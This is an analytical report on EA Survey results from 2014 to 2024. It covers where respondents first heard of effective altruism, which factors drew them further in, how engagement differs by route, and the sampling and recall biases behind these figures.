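# How people first hear of effective altruism and get involved: findings of the EA Survey, 2014 to 2026

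## What the survey asks and how far its answers can be trusted

Effective altruism (EA) is a project and a community of people who try to find out what helps others most and then do it. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers, donors and readers of a few blogs. Its members give money to or work on causes such as global poverty, farmed animals and risks to the survival of civilisation. EA has no membership roll, so most of what its organisers know about how people get involved comes from the EA Survey, a questionnaire that has run in eight editions, or waves, since 2014.

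Respondents keep naming the same organisations, sites and events:

- 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives advice on high-impact careers through a website, a podcast, a newsletter and one-to-one calls.
- Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away at least 10% of their income.
- GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the few it judges most cost-effective.
- The Life You Can Save, an organisation that grew out of the philosopher Peter Singer's book of that name and promotes giving to people in extreme poverty.
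- LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, with local meetups of its own.
- Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog, now Astral Codex Ten.
- Local and university groups, which hold talks, socials and reading courses.
- EA Global, the community's main conference series, and EAGx, its regional counterpart.
- The EA Forum, the community's online discussion site.

### Who runs it and who answers

The first wave came from two small EA organisations, .impact and Charity Science. Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed it in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. Later, .impact became Rethink Charity, which ran the survey until the research group Rethink Priorities took over.

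No list of effective altruists exists, so the survey team cannot draw a random sample and instead spreads a link as widely as it can. McGeoch and Hurford report in *EA Survey 2017 Series* that the team contacted more than 300 individuals and groups. Tags on the links let the team trace each respondent's survey referrer, meaning the newsletter, forum or Facebook group that sent them to the survey. In 2018, the EA Newsletter referred 1,228 of 3,537 people, 80,000 Hours 223 and LessWrong 22, according to Whetstone and Hurford in *EA Survey 2018 Series*. By 2024 the largest referrers were direct emails (29.4%), 80,000 Hours (18.5%) and Astral Codex Ten (14.6%).

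People need only a loose connection to EA to take part. In 2017 the analysts kept everyone who answered yes to "Could you, however loosely, be described as 'an Effective Altruist'?", and a note encouraged people who shared EA's core ideas but disliked the label to answer yes. Sleegers and Moss (2024), in *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, invited anyone who broadly identified with EA or was at all engaged with the community.

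| Wave | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | self-described effective altruists |
| 2015 | 2,904 | all the people the survey reached |
| 2017 | 1,837 | all the people the survey reached |
| 2018 | 2,607 | self-described effective altruists, out of 3,537 people |
| 2019 | 2,513 | valid responses from effective altruists |
| 2020 | 2,166 | valid responses from effective altruists |
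| 2022 | over 3,500 | respondents |
| 2024 | 2,078 | respondents |

The totals for 2015 and 2017 come from Whetstone and Hurford, the 2018 total from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, and the 2019 total from Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*. The 2022 total is a round number that the survey team gave in the discussion under Sleegers and Moss's report, *EA Survey 2022*. On these figures, the sample fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024. The sample also depends on who promotes the survey and how hard, so the drop does not show that EA shrank by that much. It does mean that a source with the same percentage share in both years was named by about 40% fewer people in 2024.

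David Moss compared Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* with outside counts to estimate how much of the community it reached. In the survey, 613 respondents called themselves members of the EA Forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts, and 907 belonged to local groups, whose organisers estimated 2,124 regular attendees. Both comparisons suggest that the survey reached around 40% of the highly engaged, meaning people who would place themselves at level 4 or 5 on its five-level scale of involvement. It reached a smaller share of everyone else, though how much smaller is a guess. The results therefore describe committed participants better than people on the edge of EA, and they leave out nearly everyone who heard of EA but did not get involved.

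### The two questions

The first-heard question in 2020 was "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" In 2018 it began with "How" instead. Respondents can pick only one answer.

The wording of the involvement question has changed over time. In 2014 the survey listed groups and asked whether each had helped respondents get more involved. From 2017 to 2019 it asked what had mattered in "getting you into" EA or had shifted respondents' behaviour towards it. Since 2020 it has asked which factors were important for getting involved in EA. Respondents can choose any number of factors and typically choose about three (the mean was 3.73 in 2024), so the shares add up to far more than 100%. This is why 80,000 Hours can have a share of 15.8% on the question about first hearing of EA and 59.2% on the involvement question in the same wave.

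The answer options have also changed. The 2018 survey had no option for podcasts, although about 19% of the comments under "Other" mentioned one. In 2019 the team added podcasts and educational courses, separated books from articles and blogs, and dropped the option for *Doing Good Better*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. In 2020 it merged books, articles and blogs again. "Friend" became part of "personal contact", which also covers relatives, partners and colleagues. In 2024 the team added the EA Forum to the options for how people got involved, and the share choosing "the online EA community" fell, very likely because Forum readers had ticked that box before.

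To compare results over time, the analysts standardise the categories, which can change the figures. For 2014, the share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong is 31.4% in the original report but 39.1% in the comparison published with the 2024 results. It is safer not to mix figures from the two.

The survey team also has to decide how to classify "Other" answers. After reading what people had written, Sleegers and Moss moved 116 of 283 into an existing category in 2022, and the team moved 64 of 170 in 2024. Some answers are hard to classify, for instance when a respondent is torn between LessWrong and 80,000 Hours.

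The categories also don't reliably show who deserves credit for introducing someone to EA. When MacAskill went on Sam Harris's podcast to promote *Doing Good Better*, a listener who discovered EA there could reasonably have answered "podcast", the book, or the organisation MacAskill worked for. Only 12 people in the 2014 wave said they had first heard of EA through a local group, but *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* raises the possibility that members of groups that were chapters of a larger organisation named the organisation instead. Giving What We Can's chapters became EA groups around 2017, so some of the apparent shift from Giving What We Can to local groups may only reflect the change of name.

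### Comparing waves and comparing cohorts

One way to look for change over time is to compare waves, for example all respondents in 2015 with all respondents in 2024. The other is to compare cohorts within a single wave, that is, respondents who got involved in different years.

Results change slowly from one wave of the survey to the next because each wave mixes new arrivals with people who joined long ago. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 12.8% of all respondents had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours, compared with 16.5% of those who got involved that year. The way the survey is distributed also varies somewhat from wave to wave, which affects comparisons.

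Cohorts within one wave share a questionnaire and a distribution campaign, but comparisons between them can be distorted because people who have left EA don't fill in the EA Survey. Suppose 100 people joined in 2012 through a blog and 100 through friends, and half of the blog's recruits have since left while everyone else stayed. A survey today would find 50 and 100, so the blog's share of the 2012 cohort would appear to be a third instead of a half. Both the 2020 and the 2022 reports include this warning. The distortion is hard to measure because roughly three quarters of the people who answered in 2022 could not be matched to a response in 2024, and it is unknown how many of them had left EA and how many had skipped the survey or used another email address.

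The same caution applies to engagement. Newer people tend to be less engaged, so a channel that has grown recently will seem to attract less committed people.

Newcomers have had less time to encounter the factors listed in the involvement question, so they tick fewer of them. The 2022 and 2024 analyses therefore give each factor as a share of all the ticks in a cohort, instead of as a share of the people in it.

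### Do the links decide the answers?

The most serious objection came from a reader of Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford's report on the 2017 wave, who argued that a survey spread through LessWrong will find many people who came to EA through LessWrong. A reply from the 80,000 Hours side strengthened the objection. 80,000 Hours had mentioned the survey only briefly, at the end of one newsletter. According to the reply, a harder push could probably have more than doubled the number of responses and tilted them towards people who had found EA through 80,000 Hours.

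McGeoch and Hurford had already used invented numbers to show how badly unequal response rates could skew the sample. In their example, there are 500 effective altruists on Slate Star Codex, all men, and 1,000 in the Facebook group, all women. If 400 of the men and 100 of the women respond, the sample is 80% male, although the population is 33% male.

The 2014 wave is the most exposed to bias from where the survey was shared. LessWrong's link brought in 288 of the 813 respondents, while the websites of 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, GiveWell and The Life You Can Save did not carry the survey. Hurford and colleagues acknowledged that this could have helped put LessWrong in first place. As an outside check, they had 80,000 Hours' survey of its own audience, which found the same top five sources but ranked LessWrong second.

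The objection has less force for LessWrong in later waves. In 2018, 22 people took the survey through LessWrong's own link, but about 12% of respondents that year, some 300 people, said they had first heard of EA on LessWrong.

80,000 Hours sends many people to the survey and is also a popular answer, so the team tested its effect on the results by removing every respondent who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours and recalculating the shares. It did this first in 2020 and again in 2024, when it ran the same test for Astral Codex Ten.

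| Referrer removed | Share of respondents | First heard of EA there | Named it as important for involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2020 | 25% | 12.8% → about 8% | about 50% → about 45% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | 18.5% | 15.8% → 11.5% | 59.2% → 53.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2024 | 14.6% | 8.4% → 4.6% | 25.4% → 16.8% |

In 2024 the removal moved 80,000 Hours from second to third place on the first-heard question but left it first on the involvement question. It affected Astral Codex Ten more, cutting its first-heard share by almost half and its involvement share by a third.

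These figures also reveal what the removed respondents must have answered (the calculation is own arithmetic, not the survey team's). The overall share is a weighted average of the two groups. If *x* is the first-heard share among people who came through 80,000 Hours in 2024, then

0.185 × *x* + 0.815 × 11.5% = 15.8%

which gives *x* ≈ 35%. So about 35% of those whom 80,000 Hours referred to the survey had first heard of EA there, against 11.5% of the rest. The referrer clearly matters. Still, nearly two thirds of the people who arrived by that route had first heard of EA somewhere else. The same sum for Astral Codex Ten gives about 31% against 4.6%.

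Taking 11.5% as the corrected figure would be a mistake. Rethink Priorities called full exclusion an extreme over-correction, since people who discovered EA through 80,000 Hours are more likely to read its newsletter and so to find the survey there. Full exclusion could lower the share even if every effective altruist responded. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and 150 came from 80,000 Hours. If 60 of those 150 and 90 of the other 850 click the 80,000 Hours link to the survey, removing everyone who clicked it lowers the share from a true 15% to 10.6%.

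If respondents who came through the other referrers fairly represent everyone else, 11.5% is a lower bound on the true share. Nobody knows whether the survey over-samples the 80,000 Hours audience, which would put the true share between 11.5% and 15.8%, or under-samples it, which would put the share above 15.8%.

One comparison uses answers collected without the survey's links. In late 2017 Julia Wise and other moderators of the EA Facebook group collected 100 answers from people joining the group, who had to write in their own words how they had heard of EA. Mulcahy and colleagues compared these with the answers of the 406 survey respondents who belonged to the group and had joined in 2016 or 2017. Among the 406, 19% named a personal contact, 10% 80,000 Hours, 7% *Doing Good Better* and 6% a TED talk. Mulcahy and colleagues found that the two sets of answers matched closely, even though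 the Facebook question was compulsory and free-text while the survey question was voluntary and multiple-choice. This suggests that the answer format made little difference. The match is weaker evidence on the main objection, because both samples consist of Facebook users, and with 100 answers a share of 10% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

### What people can remember

Respondents often have to recall something that happened five or more years ago, perhaps in a month when they came across EA in several places, and some get it wrong. In the 2018 wave, six of 2,473 respondents said they had heard of EA from 80,000 Hours in 2009 or 2010, but 80,000 Hours began informally in early 2011 and chose its name at the end of that year. These mistakes can be detected only because the answers are impossible. If a respondent mixes up two organisations that both existed at the time,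 the mistake can't be detected. David Moss, who has worked on the analysis since the first wave, remarked that a surprising number of people confuse 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the organisation behind EA Global.

Respondents don't reliably report even how they reached the survey. Only 45% of those who arrived through the LessWrong link in 2014 said they had found it on LessWrong, and in 2017 about 73% of those who came through the EA Newsletter named the newsletter. Many had probably seen the survey in more than one place, and people are just as likely to come across EA itself in more than one place. Mulcahy and colleagues point out that the involvement question is less affected by this, because respondents can tick everything that mattered instead of deciding what came first.

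## 2014 to 2022: Where people first heard of effective altruism

In the first wave, in May 2014, LessWrong was more than twice as common as any other answer. Hurford and colleagues counted 255 people (31.4% of the sample) who had first heard of EA there, against 119 who named a friend, 82 who named Giving What We Can and 41 who named 80,000 Hours. The later standardised comparison gives 39.1% for LessWrong. It seems to use a smaller denominator, since the same 255 people make up 39.1% of the sample when the 68 who gave no answer and the 92 who chose "Other" are excluded.

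In the survey that .impact ran in November 2015, LessWrong was again the most common place where people first heard of effective altruism, named by 20% of the 2,352 effective altruists in the sample. Another 11% named personal connections, and 11% named books, articles or blog posts. A fifth of the sample skipped the question, so about 25% of those who answered named LessWrong. By 2017 LessWrong had fallen to second, behind personal contacts, and it has not led since.

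| Wave | Personal contact | 80,000 Hours | LessWrong | Slate Star Codex | Local group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 14.6% (friends) | 5.0% | 31.4% | – | 1.5% |
| 2015 | 11% | – | 20% | – | – |
| 2017 | 1st | 5th | 2nd | 4th | – |
| 2018 | 16% | 8% | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| 2019 | 14% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| 2020 | 16.3% | 12.8% | about 8% | about 5% | 7–8% |
| 2022 | 22.6% | 13.5% | – | 4.4% | about 8% |

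The table gives the original shares, not the standardised ones, except in the 2017 row, which gives ranks. A dash marks a missing figure. The approximate 2020 shares are the 2019 figures plus the changes that Rethink Priorities reported. In 2022, books, articles and blog posts came third, at 13.1%, just behind 80,000 Hours.

### Why LessWrong fell

LessWrong's lead in 2014 was partly due to the survey's heavy promotion there, but its later decline also appears in the 2017 data alone. Mulcahy and colleagues grouped the 2017 respondents by the year they had joined effective altruism. LessWrong was among the top three sources for every year from 2009 to 2015, then dropped out of the top five for 2016. Changes in promotion between surveys can't have produced this pattern.

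A reader of *EA Survey 2022* asked whether sites like LessWrong were getting worse at recruiting, or whether each site's share was shrinking only because there were now so many other routes. Absolute numbers can distinguish these explanations, because if new routes had only reduced LessWrong's share, it would have kept bringing in as many people as before.

The number of people who came from LessWrong fell, as well as its share. In *How do people get involved in EA?*, Moss looked at how many respondents to the 2018 wave had come from each source in each year. The numbers were rising for most sources but had been falling since 2015 for LessWrong and Giving What We Can. LessWrong's total also fell between waves, from about 470 people (20%) in 2015 to about 205 (9.6%) in 2019, although slightly more people answered the question in 2019.

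Mulcahy and colleagues attribute the fall to the decline of the LessWrong community itself. Many of its writers and readers had moved to other blogs, especially Slate Star Codex, which began to bring in more people at about the time LessWrong brought in fewer. But Slate Star Codex made up for only part of LessWrong's loss. Their combined share was 17% in 2018 and about 13% in 2020, well below LessWrong's share alone in 2014.

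### Giving What We Can and its chapters

Giving What We Can was one of the biggest sources in the first years of EA, but its share then dropped quickly. In the 2018 survey, it accounted for no more than 5% of the respondents who had first heard of EA in any one year after 2012.

The conversion of Giving What We Can's chapters into EA groups around 2017 can't explain a fall that began after 2011, although *GWWC's new community strategy* credits the chapters with some of the organisation's strongest growth. Giving What We Can merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2016, and chapters were still active that winter, when 51 people in a pledge campaign said they had first heard of Giving What We Can through them. *Local group support overview* describes groups with the Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours name as a small minority only after the merger.

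EA's growth better explains the early part of the decline in Giving What We Can's share. EA was tiny at first. Among respondents to the 2018 wave, a little over 200 had first heard of it in 2009–2012, compared with 700 in 2017. Giving What We Can could have kept bringing in the same number of people each year and still lost most of its share. The number it brought in began to fall only after 2015, and the loss of the chapters may explain some of that later decline, but not its start.

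GiveWell's share also fell. In the discussion of the 2022 results, David Moss reported that the number of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through GiveWell had stayed similar across waves, while the number for Giving What We Can was below its earlier peak. The growth of newer routes therefore explains the fall in GiveWell's share, but only part of the fall in Giving What We Can's.

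That needn't mean it became worse at finding donors. One of its staff replied in the same discussion that its membership had grown steadily, and that people interested mainly in giving sometimes felt the EA community wasn't the right place for them. Such people can keep their pledge for life and never see the EA Survey. The evidence for this explanation is anecdotal, but it would explain how membership could grow while the number of survey respondents shrank.

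### The rise of 80,000 Hours

The number of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours rose from 41 in 2014 to roughly 205 in 2018 and 245 in 2020, so its growing share was not just a side effect of LessWrong's decline.

80,000 Hours became a much more common first contact with EA between 2014 and 2017, and growth in its website traffic is the obvious explanation. The site had about 157,000 unique visitors in 2014, 541,000 in 2015, 979,000 in 2016 and 1.59 million in 2017. In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours accounted for 9% of respondents who had first heard of EA in 2016 and 13% of those who had first heard of it in 2017.

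Traffic to the 80,000 Hours website and its share of new people then levelled off. The site had between 1.3 and 1.7 million visitors a year from 2017 to 2021. According to Rethink Priorities, 80,000 Hours brought in 17% of new people in both 2018 and 2019, and 16.5% of the 2020 cohort. Its share of the whole sample kept rising as these newer cohorts gradually replaced people who had joined when it typically brought in 5%.

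Marketing explains less than one might think, because the large budgets came late. There were some early campaigns, such as in autumn 2016, when 80,000 Hours (2016) signed up 10,000 students at 12 universities to its newsletter and gained another 15,000 subscribers by promoting its book. By its own account, 80,000 Hours spent $2.65 million on marketing in 2022, up from about $120,000 in 2021. The money went mostly on free books for new subscribers, sponsored placements with online creators, and digital ads. New newsletter subscriptions rose from 30,000 to 167,000 in a year.

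A commenter on the 2022 results called this kind of spending "the elephant in the room", but the share of respondents who had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours rose by less than one percentage point between 2020 and 2022. Nearly all the growth in that share up to 2022 came before the big campaign. People recruited by the campaign had little time to get involved and find the 2022 survey.

Advertising also comes up rarely in the written answers. In 2019, 92 people explained how they had come across 80,000 Hours. About 23% had been searching for something like "careers that do the most good", and 17% had heard of it from someone they knew. Searching was again the most common answer in 2022, and few people mentioned ads, although some of those who searched may have clicked on a Google ad.

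### One cohort, two answers

Results for the same cohort can differ from one survey to the next. In the 2018 survey, 25% of respondents who had first heard of EA that year named 80,000 Hours. In the 2019 survey, 17% of that cohort did.

The two surveys reached different groups of people who had discovered EA in 2018. The first ran partway through that year, so it included only newcomers who had found the survey within a few months of discovering EA, which readers of the 80,000 Hours newsletter would have been more likely to do. By autumn 2019, people who arrived later in 2018 could answer too, and some of the early ones had probably left. We can't tell how much each of these mattered, but a gap of eight points is large enough to make figures for the newest cohort in any survey provisional.

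The mix of routes within older cohorts also changes from one survey to the next. In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' 2020 results, Moss compared the 2019 and 2020 surveys. Among people who had joined between about 2014 and 2017, the group who came through podcasts had shrunk by 2020, while the group who came through personal contacts had changed less. Podcasts may therefore have mattered more in those years than a later survey would suggest.

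### Friends, partners and colleagues

The share of respondents who first heard of EA through personal contact rose from 16.3% in 2020 to 22.6% in 2022, the largest rise in the table. The 2022 analysis found no clear difference between older and newer cohorts on this answer, which suggests that newcomers did not drive the increase.

A change in who took the survey seems more likely. In 2022 the third-largest survey referrer was a link that respondents could share, and people who get the survey from a friend may well have first heard of EA from a friend too. This explanation is a guess, but the share fell back in 2024, which is at least evidence against a lasting change in how people first hear of EA.

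Over half of the 200 people who gave details in 2019 had heard of EA from a friend, 8% from a partner, 7% from family and 5% from a colleague. In 2024 the survey team sorted 201 such comments. Friends were again the most common source, at 35.3%, and family, which this time included partners, accounted for 16.9%. Another 12.9% named a particular person, usually someone well known in EA.

In 2022, 30.2% of women, non-binary people and those who described their gender another way had first heard of EA from a personal contact, compared with 18.4% of men. In 2019, women made up 43% of people who first heard of EA through personal contacts and 40% of those who did so through books, but only 15% for LessWrong and 11% for podcasts.

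In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 16% of respondents were women, so the people who came to EA from the site had roughly the same gender mix as its users. But LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and podcasts don't explain most of EA's gender imbalance. Without the people who came from them, women would still have made up only 31% of the 2019 sample.

### The books, talks and podcasts people name

The survey has no separate answer option for Peter Singer, but respondents often mention him in their written comments. About 30% of the people who chose "Other" in 2018 mentioned him. In 2019, when the survey invited everyone to add details, 17.6% of the comments mentioned him, more than anyone or anything else. Moss had suggested in 2018 that Singer "should probably be his own category", then decided against it. People encounter Singer through a book, a talk or a university course, so a separate option would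 have required other, awkwardly worded options such as "Book (except Peter Singer)".

Among the 139 people who gave details of a book in 2019, half mentioned Singer and 35% mentioned MacAskill. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* was the most common title, at 35%, because Singer's readers were split between *The Life You Can Save* (22%) and *The Most Good You Can Do* (19%), and many wrote only his name. In 2022, people again mentioned Singer's books, taken together, much more often than MacAskill's.

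The order was much the same in the 2024 survey. Of 220 people who gave details of a book, article or blog post, 34.7% named Singer and 18.9% MacAskill. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 50% and 35% of 2019, which covered books alone. A fairer comparison is with the 111 people who specified a book in 2024. Of these, 29.7% named *Doing Good Better*, 20.7% *The Life You Can Save* and 9% *The Most Good You Can Do*, while another 9% mentioned a Singer book without its title.

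Only 4.5% of those 111 people named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist. But many of its readers chose LessWrong as their answer instead. In 2019, 24% of the 58 comments from people who had chosen LessWrong mentioned the book, while LessWrong events and local groups each appeared in 14%. A good part of the LessWrong category was therefore people who had heard of effective altruism through the book or a meetup rather than the forum itself.

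The articles and blogs people named were more varied. Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which argues that people in rich countries ought to give far more to relieve suffering abroad, was the article named most often in both 2022 (13 people) and 2024 (six). In 2024, three people had first heard of EA from coverage of Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Kelsey Piper's *The Unit of Caring* and Ozy Brennan's *Thing of Things* were among the blogs named most often in both years.

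Singer also accounts for most of the people who came through TED talks. In 2014, his talk on effective altruism had its own answer option, which 37 people chose. By 2019, the option covered all TED talks, but 78% of the 76 people who gave details named Singer. TED talks brought in more respondents in 2013 than in any other year, and Slate Star Codex peaked in 2017.

Podcasts grew later and faster than other sources. They were the first contact for 5.6% of all respondents in 2019, but for 15.2% of the people who got involved in 2020, close behind personal contacts and 80,000 Hours. The writer Sam Harris, who interviewed MacAskill in 2016 and 2020, accounted for 59% of the podcast answers, so about 9% of newcomers in 2020 first heard of effective altruism through his podcast.

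Harris still accounted for 62.6% of the podcasts people named in 2022 and 50.7% in 2024, when Tim Ferriss was next at 8.8%. His listeners are also unusually uniform. In 2022, 87% were men, 86% were white, and their average age was 31.

Few respondents reported first hearing of EA from the 80,000 Hours podcast. In 2019, 1% of the podcast comments mentioned it. Some of its listeners may have chosen "80,000 Hours" instead, but few people who chose that answer mentioned the podcast either. Most of its audience had probably already heard of EA.

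### Who gets the credit?

In 2018, Ben Todd, co-founder and then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, and David Moss disagreed about how to treat the overlap between podcasts, books and organisations. Todd argued that the analysts could reasonably count people who had heard MacAskill on Sam Harris's or Joe Rogan's podcast under *Doing Good Better*, or under the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, where MacAskill was working at the time. He also thought the analysts should perhaps drop the "search" and "Facebook" categories, because people use them to find something else, usually a friend's post or an organisation's page.

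Moss agreed that the organisations deserved credit for the interviews, but doubted that the survey could be used to assign it. Respondents would need to know, and remember years later, who a podcast guest worked for and what he was there to promote. Many comments said only "Sam Harris", and at least one person meant an episode with Singer. *Doing Good Better* and 80,000 Hours were also already on the list that year, and these people wrote in a podcast instead.

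In 2019 about 205 people chose 80,000 Hours as the place they first heard of effective altruism. Of those who gave details under other headings, about 72 had heard MacAskill on a podcast and about 49 had read *Doing Good Better*. If all of them were counted under 80,000 Hours, its share would rise from 9.6% to about 15%, above that of personal contact.

Moss was right about the questionnaire, because "podcast" records what the respondent experienced and is the more useful answer for anyone deciding whether to accept an interview. Todd's way of counting is suited to judging what an organisation's work has achieved, but it requires evidence from outside the survey about who arranged what.

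Even then, several organisations can claim credit for the same listener. The Giving What We Can employee who commented on the 2022 results said that the organisation had done a lot of work behind the scenes on the 2020 Harris episode, which coincided with Harris's company taking the Giving What We Can pledge. Someone who discovered EA through that episode would appear in the survey under "podcast".

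## 2018 to 2024: What drew people further in, and what the most engaged name

Few people get involved in effective altruism because of a single podcast or book. When the survey asks what got them involved, respondents typically tick about three factors. 80,000 Hours has been the most commonly ticked factor in every wave since 2019.

| Factor | 2014 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
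| 80,000 Hours | about 20% | about 47% | about 50% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Personal contact | about 30% | about 34% | 35.4% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| GiveWell | – | about 42% | 34.8% | – | 34.2% |
| EA groups | about 10% | 23.5% | – | 36.8% | 30.6% |
| LessWrong | 44.1% | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% |

The 2014 column and the LessWrong row come from the standardised comparison, and a dash marks a missing figure.

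In 2014, the top three answers for what drew people further into EA were LessWrong, GiveWell and personal contact. By 2017 GiveWell led, then books and blogs, then 80,000 Hours, according to Mulcahy and colleagues. LessWrong's share had more than halved by then but has stayed near 20% since, while its share on the first-heard question kept falling, into single digits. So a good number of people who first heard of EA elsewhere still found LessWrong important later.

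Part of the jump between 2020 and 2022 comes from people selecting more factors. The average rose about 12%, from 3.3 factors to 3.7. If every factor had grown in proportion, 80,000 Hours would have reached 56% and personal contact about 40%. The extra selections can therefore account for most of the rise for 80,000 Hours, but personal contact rose by more than they can explain. Comparing 2019 with 2024 avoids this problem because the averages were almost equal (3.71 and 3.73). Between those years, 80,000 Hours gained about 12 points, personal contact 11 and groups 7, while GiveWell lost 8.

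The fall in the figure for groups since 2022 is partly due to who took the survey. Without the people who arrived through Astral Codex Ten, the 2024 figures would be 33.4% for groups and 31.5% for GiveWell, which would put groups back in third place. GiveWell seems to matter less to newcomers, though. In 2024 it received about 15% of all selections from the oldest cohorts and 5.3% from the newest. The share for 80,000 Hours rose from about 10% in the oldest cohorts to about 15% in the newest.

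### Why the two questions rank sources differently

In 2024, fewer than 5% of respondents first heard of effective altruism through GiveWell, yet a third said it was important for getting them involved. The gap between these two shares varies between sources in Rethink Priorities' 2019 figures.

| Source, 2019 | First heard of EA there | Important for involvement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 14% | about 34% | 2.4 |
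| Local group | 5.2% | 23.5% | 4.5 |
| 80,000 Hours | 9.6% | about 47% | 5 |
| Giving What We Can | 2.5% | about 25% | 10 |
| EA Global | 0.2% | about 10% | 50 |

Respondents could name only one first contact but ticked 3.7 factors on average, so a source that made up the same share of answers at both stages would have a ratio of nearly four. The ratio for personal contact is well below that, which means friends and relatives account for a larger share of first contacts than of later influences.

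Giving What We Can and EA Global are at the other end. Few people would pledge a tenth of their income or fly to an EA conference before they knew something about EA. There are exceptions, such as an 80,000 Hours employee who had barely heard of EA when a friend suggested coming along to an EA Global. Only about four people in the 2019 wave named EA Global as their first contact, so its ratio of 50 is very rough.

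The 2017 analysts thought GiveWell, books and 80,000 Hours ranked high on the involvement question because they all have a lot of detailed material for someone who is already curious.

The survey team checked the 2018 data for sets of factors that people tended to select together, such as an "online" route through blogs and forums or an "offline" route through groups and friends, and found almost none. Someone who ticked one factor was slightly more likely to tick any other, but the only pair with a noticeable link was local groups and personal contact, which makes sense because people meet each other at groups.

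### Which routes bring the most dedicated people?

A count of recruits gives the same weight to someone who reads the occasional article as to someone who changes career. In 2018 Ben Todd asked the survey team to repeat the analysis for the 20% of respondents who seemed most dedicated, to gauge each source's quality as well as its reach.

Rethink Priorities tried two proxies for dedication. The first was EA Forum membership, which applied to 20.1% of respondents. The second was having taken the Giving What We Can pledge and also having changed career because of EA, or expecting to, which applied to 22.9%. Only 43% of Forum members also met the second criterion.

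The number of dedicated people each source brought in was almost proportional to the total number it brought in. Across sources, the correlation with total recruits was 0.93 for Forum members, 0.97 for pledges and 0.99 for career changes, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because the sources differ so much in size. Suppose four sources recruit 400, 200, 100 and 20 people, and 20%, 30%, 20% and 10% of them join the Forum. Recruits from the best source are then three times as likely to join as those from the worst, but the correlation between recruits and Forum members is still 0.96. A correlation of 0.93 rules out the idea that dedicated people come mostly from a few small, select sources, but one source could still be two or three times better than another at producing them.

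In the raw percentages, Forum members were less likely than other respondents to have first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours or Slate Star Codex, and more likely to have first heard of it from LessWrong. Pledgers were far more likely than other respondents to have first heard of EA from Giving What We Can, as one would expect, since it runs the pledge. Models that used where people had first heard of EA, along with other answers, to predict Forum membership did no better than chance.

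They warned that a high percentage can even be a bad sign. If a group puts off everyone except its keenest recruits, only they are left to take the survey, which makes the group look excellent.

### How time distorts the comparison

As newer people tend to be less engaged, the raw percentages also penalise any source that has grown recently.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 10% of newcomers and 50% of long-standing participants are highly engaged, whichever route they came by. Route A has grown recently, so 80% of its people are newcomers. Route B was popular years ago, so only 20% of its people are newcomers.

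Route A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

Route B: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

The two routes are equally good at every stage, but Route B appears more than twice as good. Comparing only newcomers would show no difference between the routes.

People from different sources do differ in how long they have been in EA. In the discussion of *EA Survey 2022*, David Moss reported that people who came through TED talks had been in EA for 4.8 years on average, compared with 3.8 for Slate Star Codex and 2.6 for podcasts. TED talks are a more common source among highly engaged people, while podcasts and Slate Star Codex are less common, as we would expect from time in EA alone.

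Models that control for time in EA have given mixed results. In 2019, where people had first heard of EA did not significantly predict their engagement. In 2020, people who had come through personal contacts or educational courses were still somewhat more engaged than average after controlling for age and time in EA, and there was some evidence that Slate Star Codex readers were less engaged. These results cannot establish whether a source makes people more engaged or attracts people who would have been engaged anyway.

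These small differences bear on an old worry, shared by many in EA, that broad publicity would bring in crowds of people with a shallow interest. Rethink Priorities argued in 2019 that no route seemed to be doing so, since most supplied highly engaged people roughly in proportion to the total number they brought in. But that describes outreach at its existing scale. If members tried to recruit more of their friends, they would presumably start with the most promising ones and get less interested people as they went on.

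### What highly engaged people name

The survey gives examples for each level of its engagement scale, and counts levels 4 and 5 as high engagement. Level 3 includes attending regular events at a local group, level 4 includes attending an EA Global or applying for career coaching, and level 5 includes helping to lead a group or working at an EA organisation.

In 2024, highly engaged and less engaged respondents differed modestly in how they first heard of effective altruism, and much more in their answers to the involvement question. Personal contact was how 19.9% of the highly engaged and 15.6% of the less engaged first heard of it, and groups were the source for 10.1% and 6.4%. The less engaged more often first heard of it through 80,000 Hours (18.2% against 13.9%) or Astral Codex Ten (11.9% against 5.4%).

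| Important for involvement, 2024 | High engagement | Low engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| EA group | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| Book | 36.1% | 18.3% |
| GiveWell | 30.9% | 38.2% |
| EA Global | 24.9% | 3.3% |
| EAGx | 23.4% | 4.6% |
| EA Forum | 23.3% | 11.4% |
| Podcast | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 20.6% | 31.0% |
| EA Virtual Programs (online courses) | 9.4% | 4.5% |

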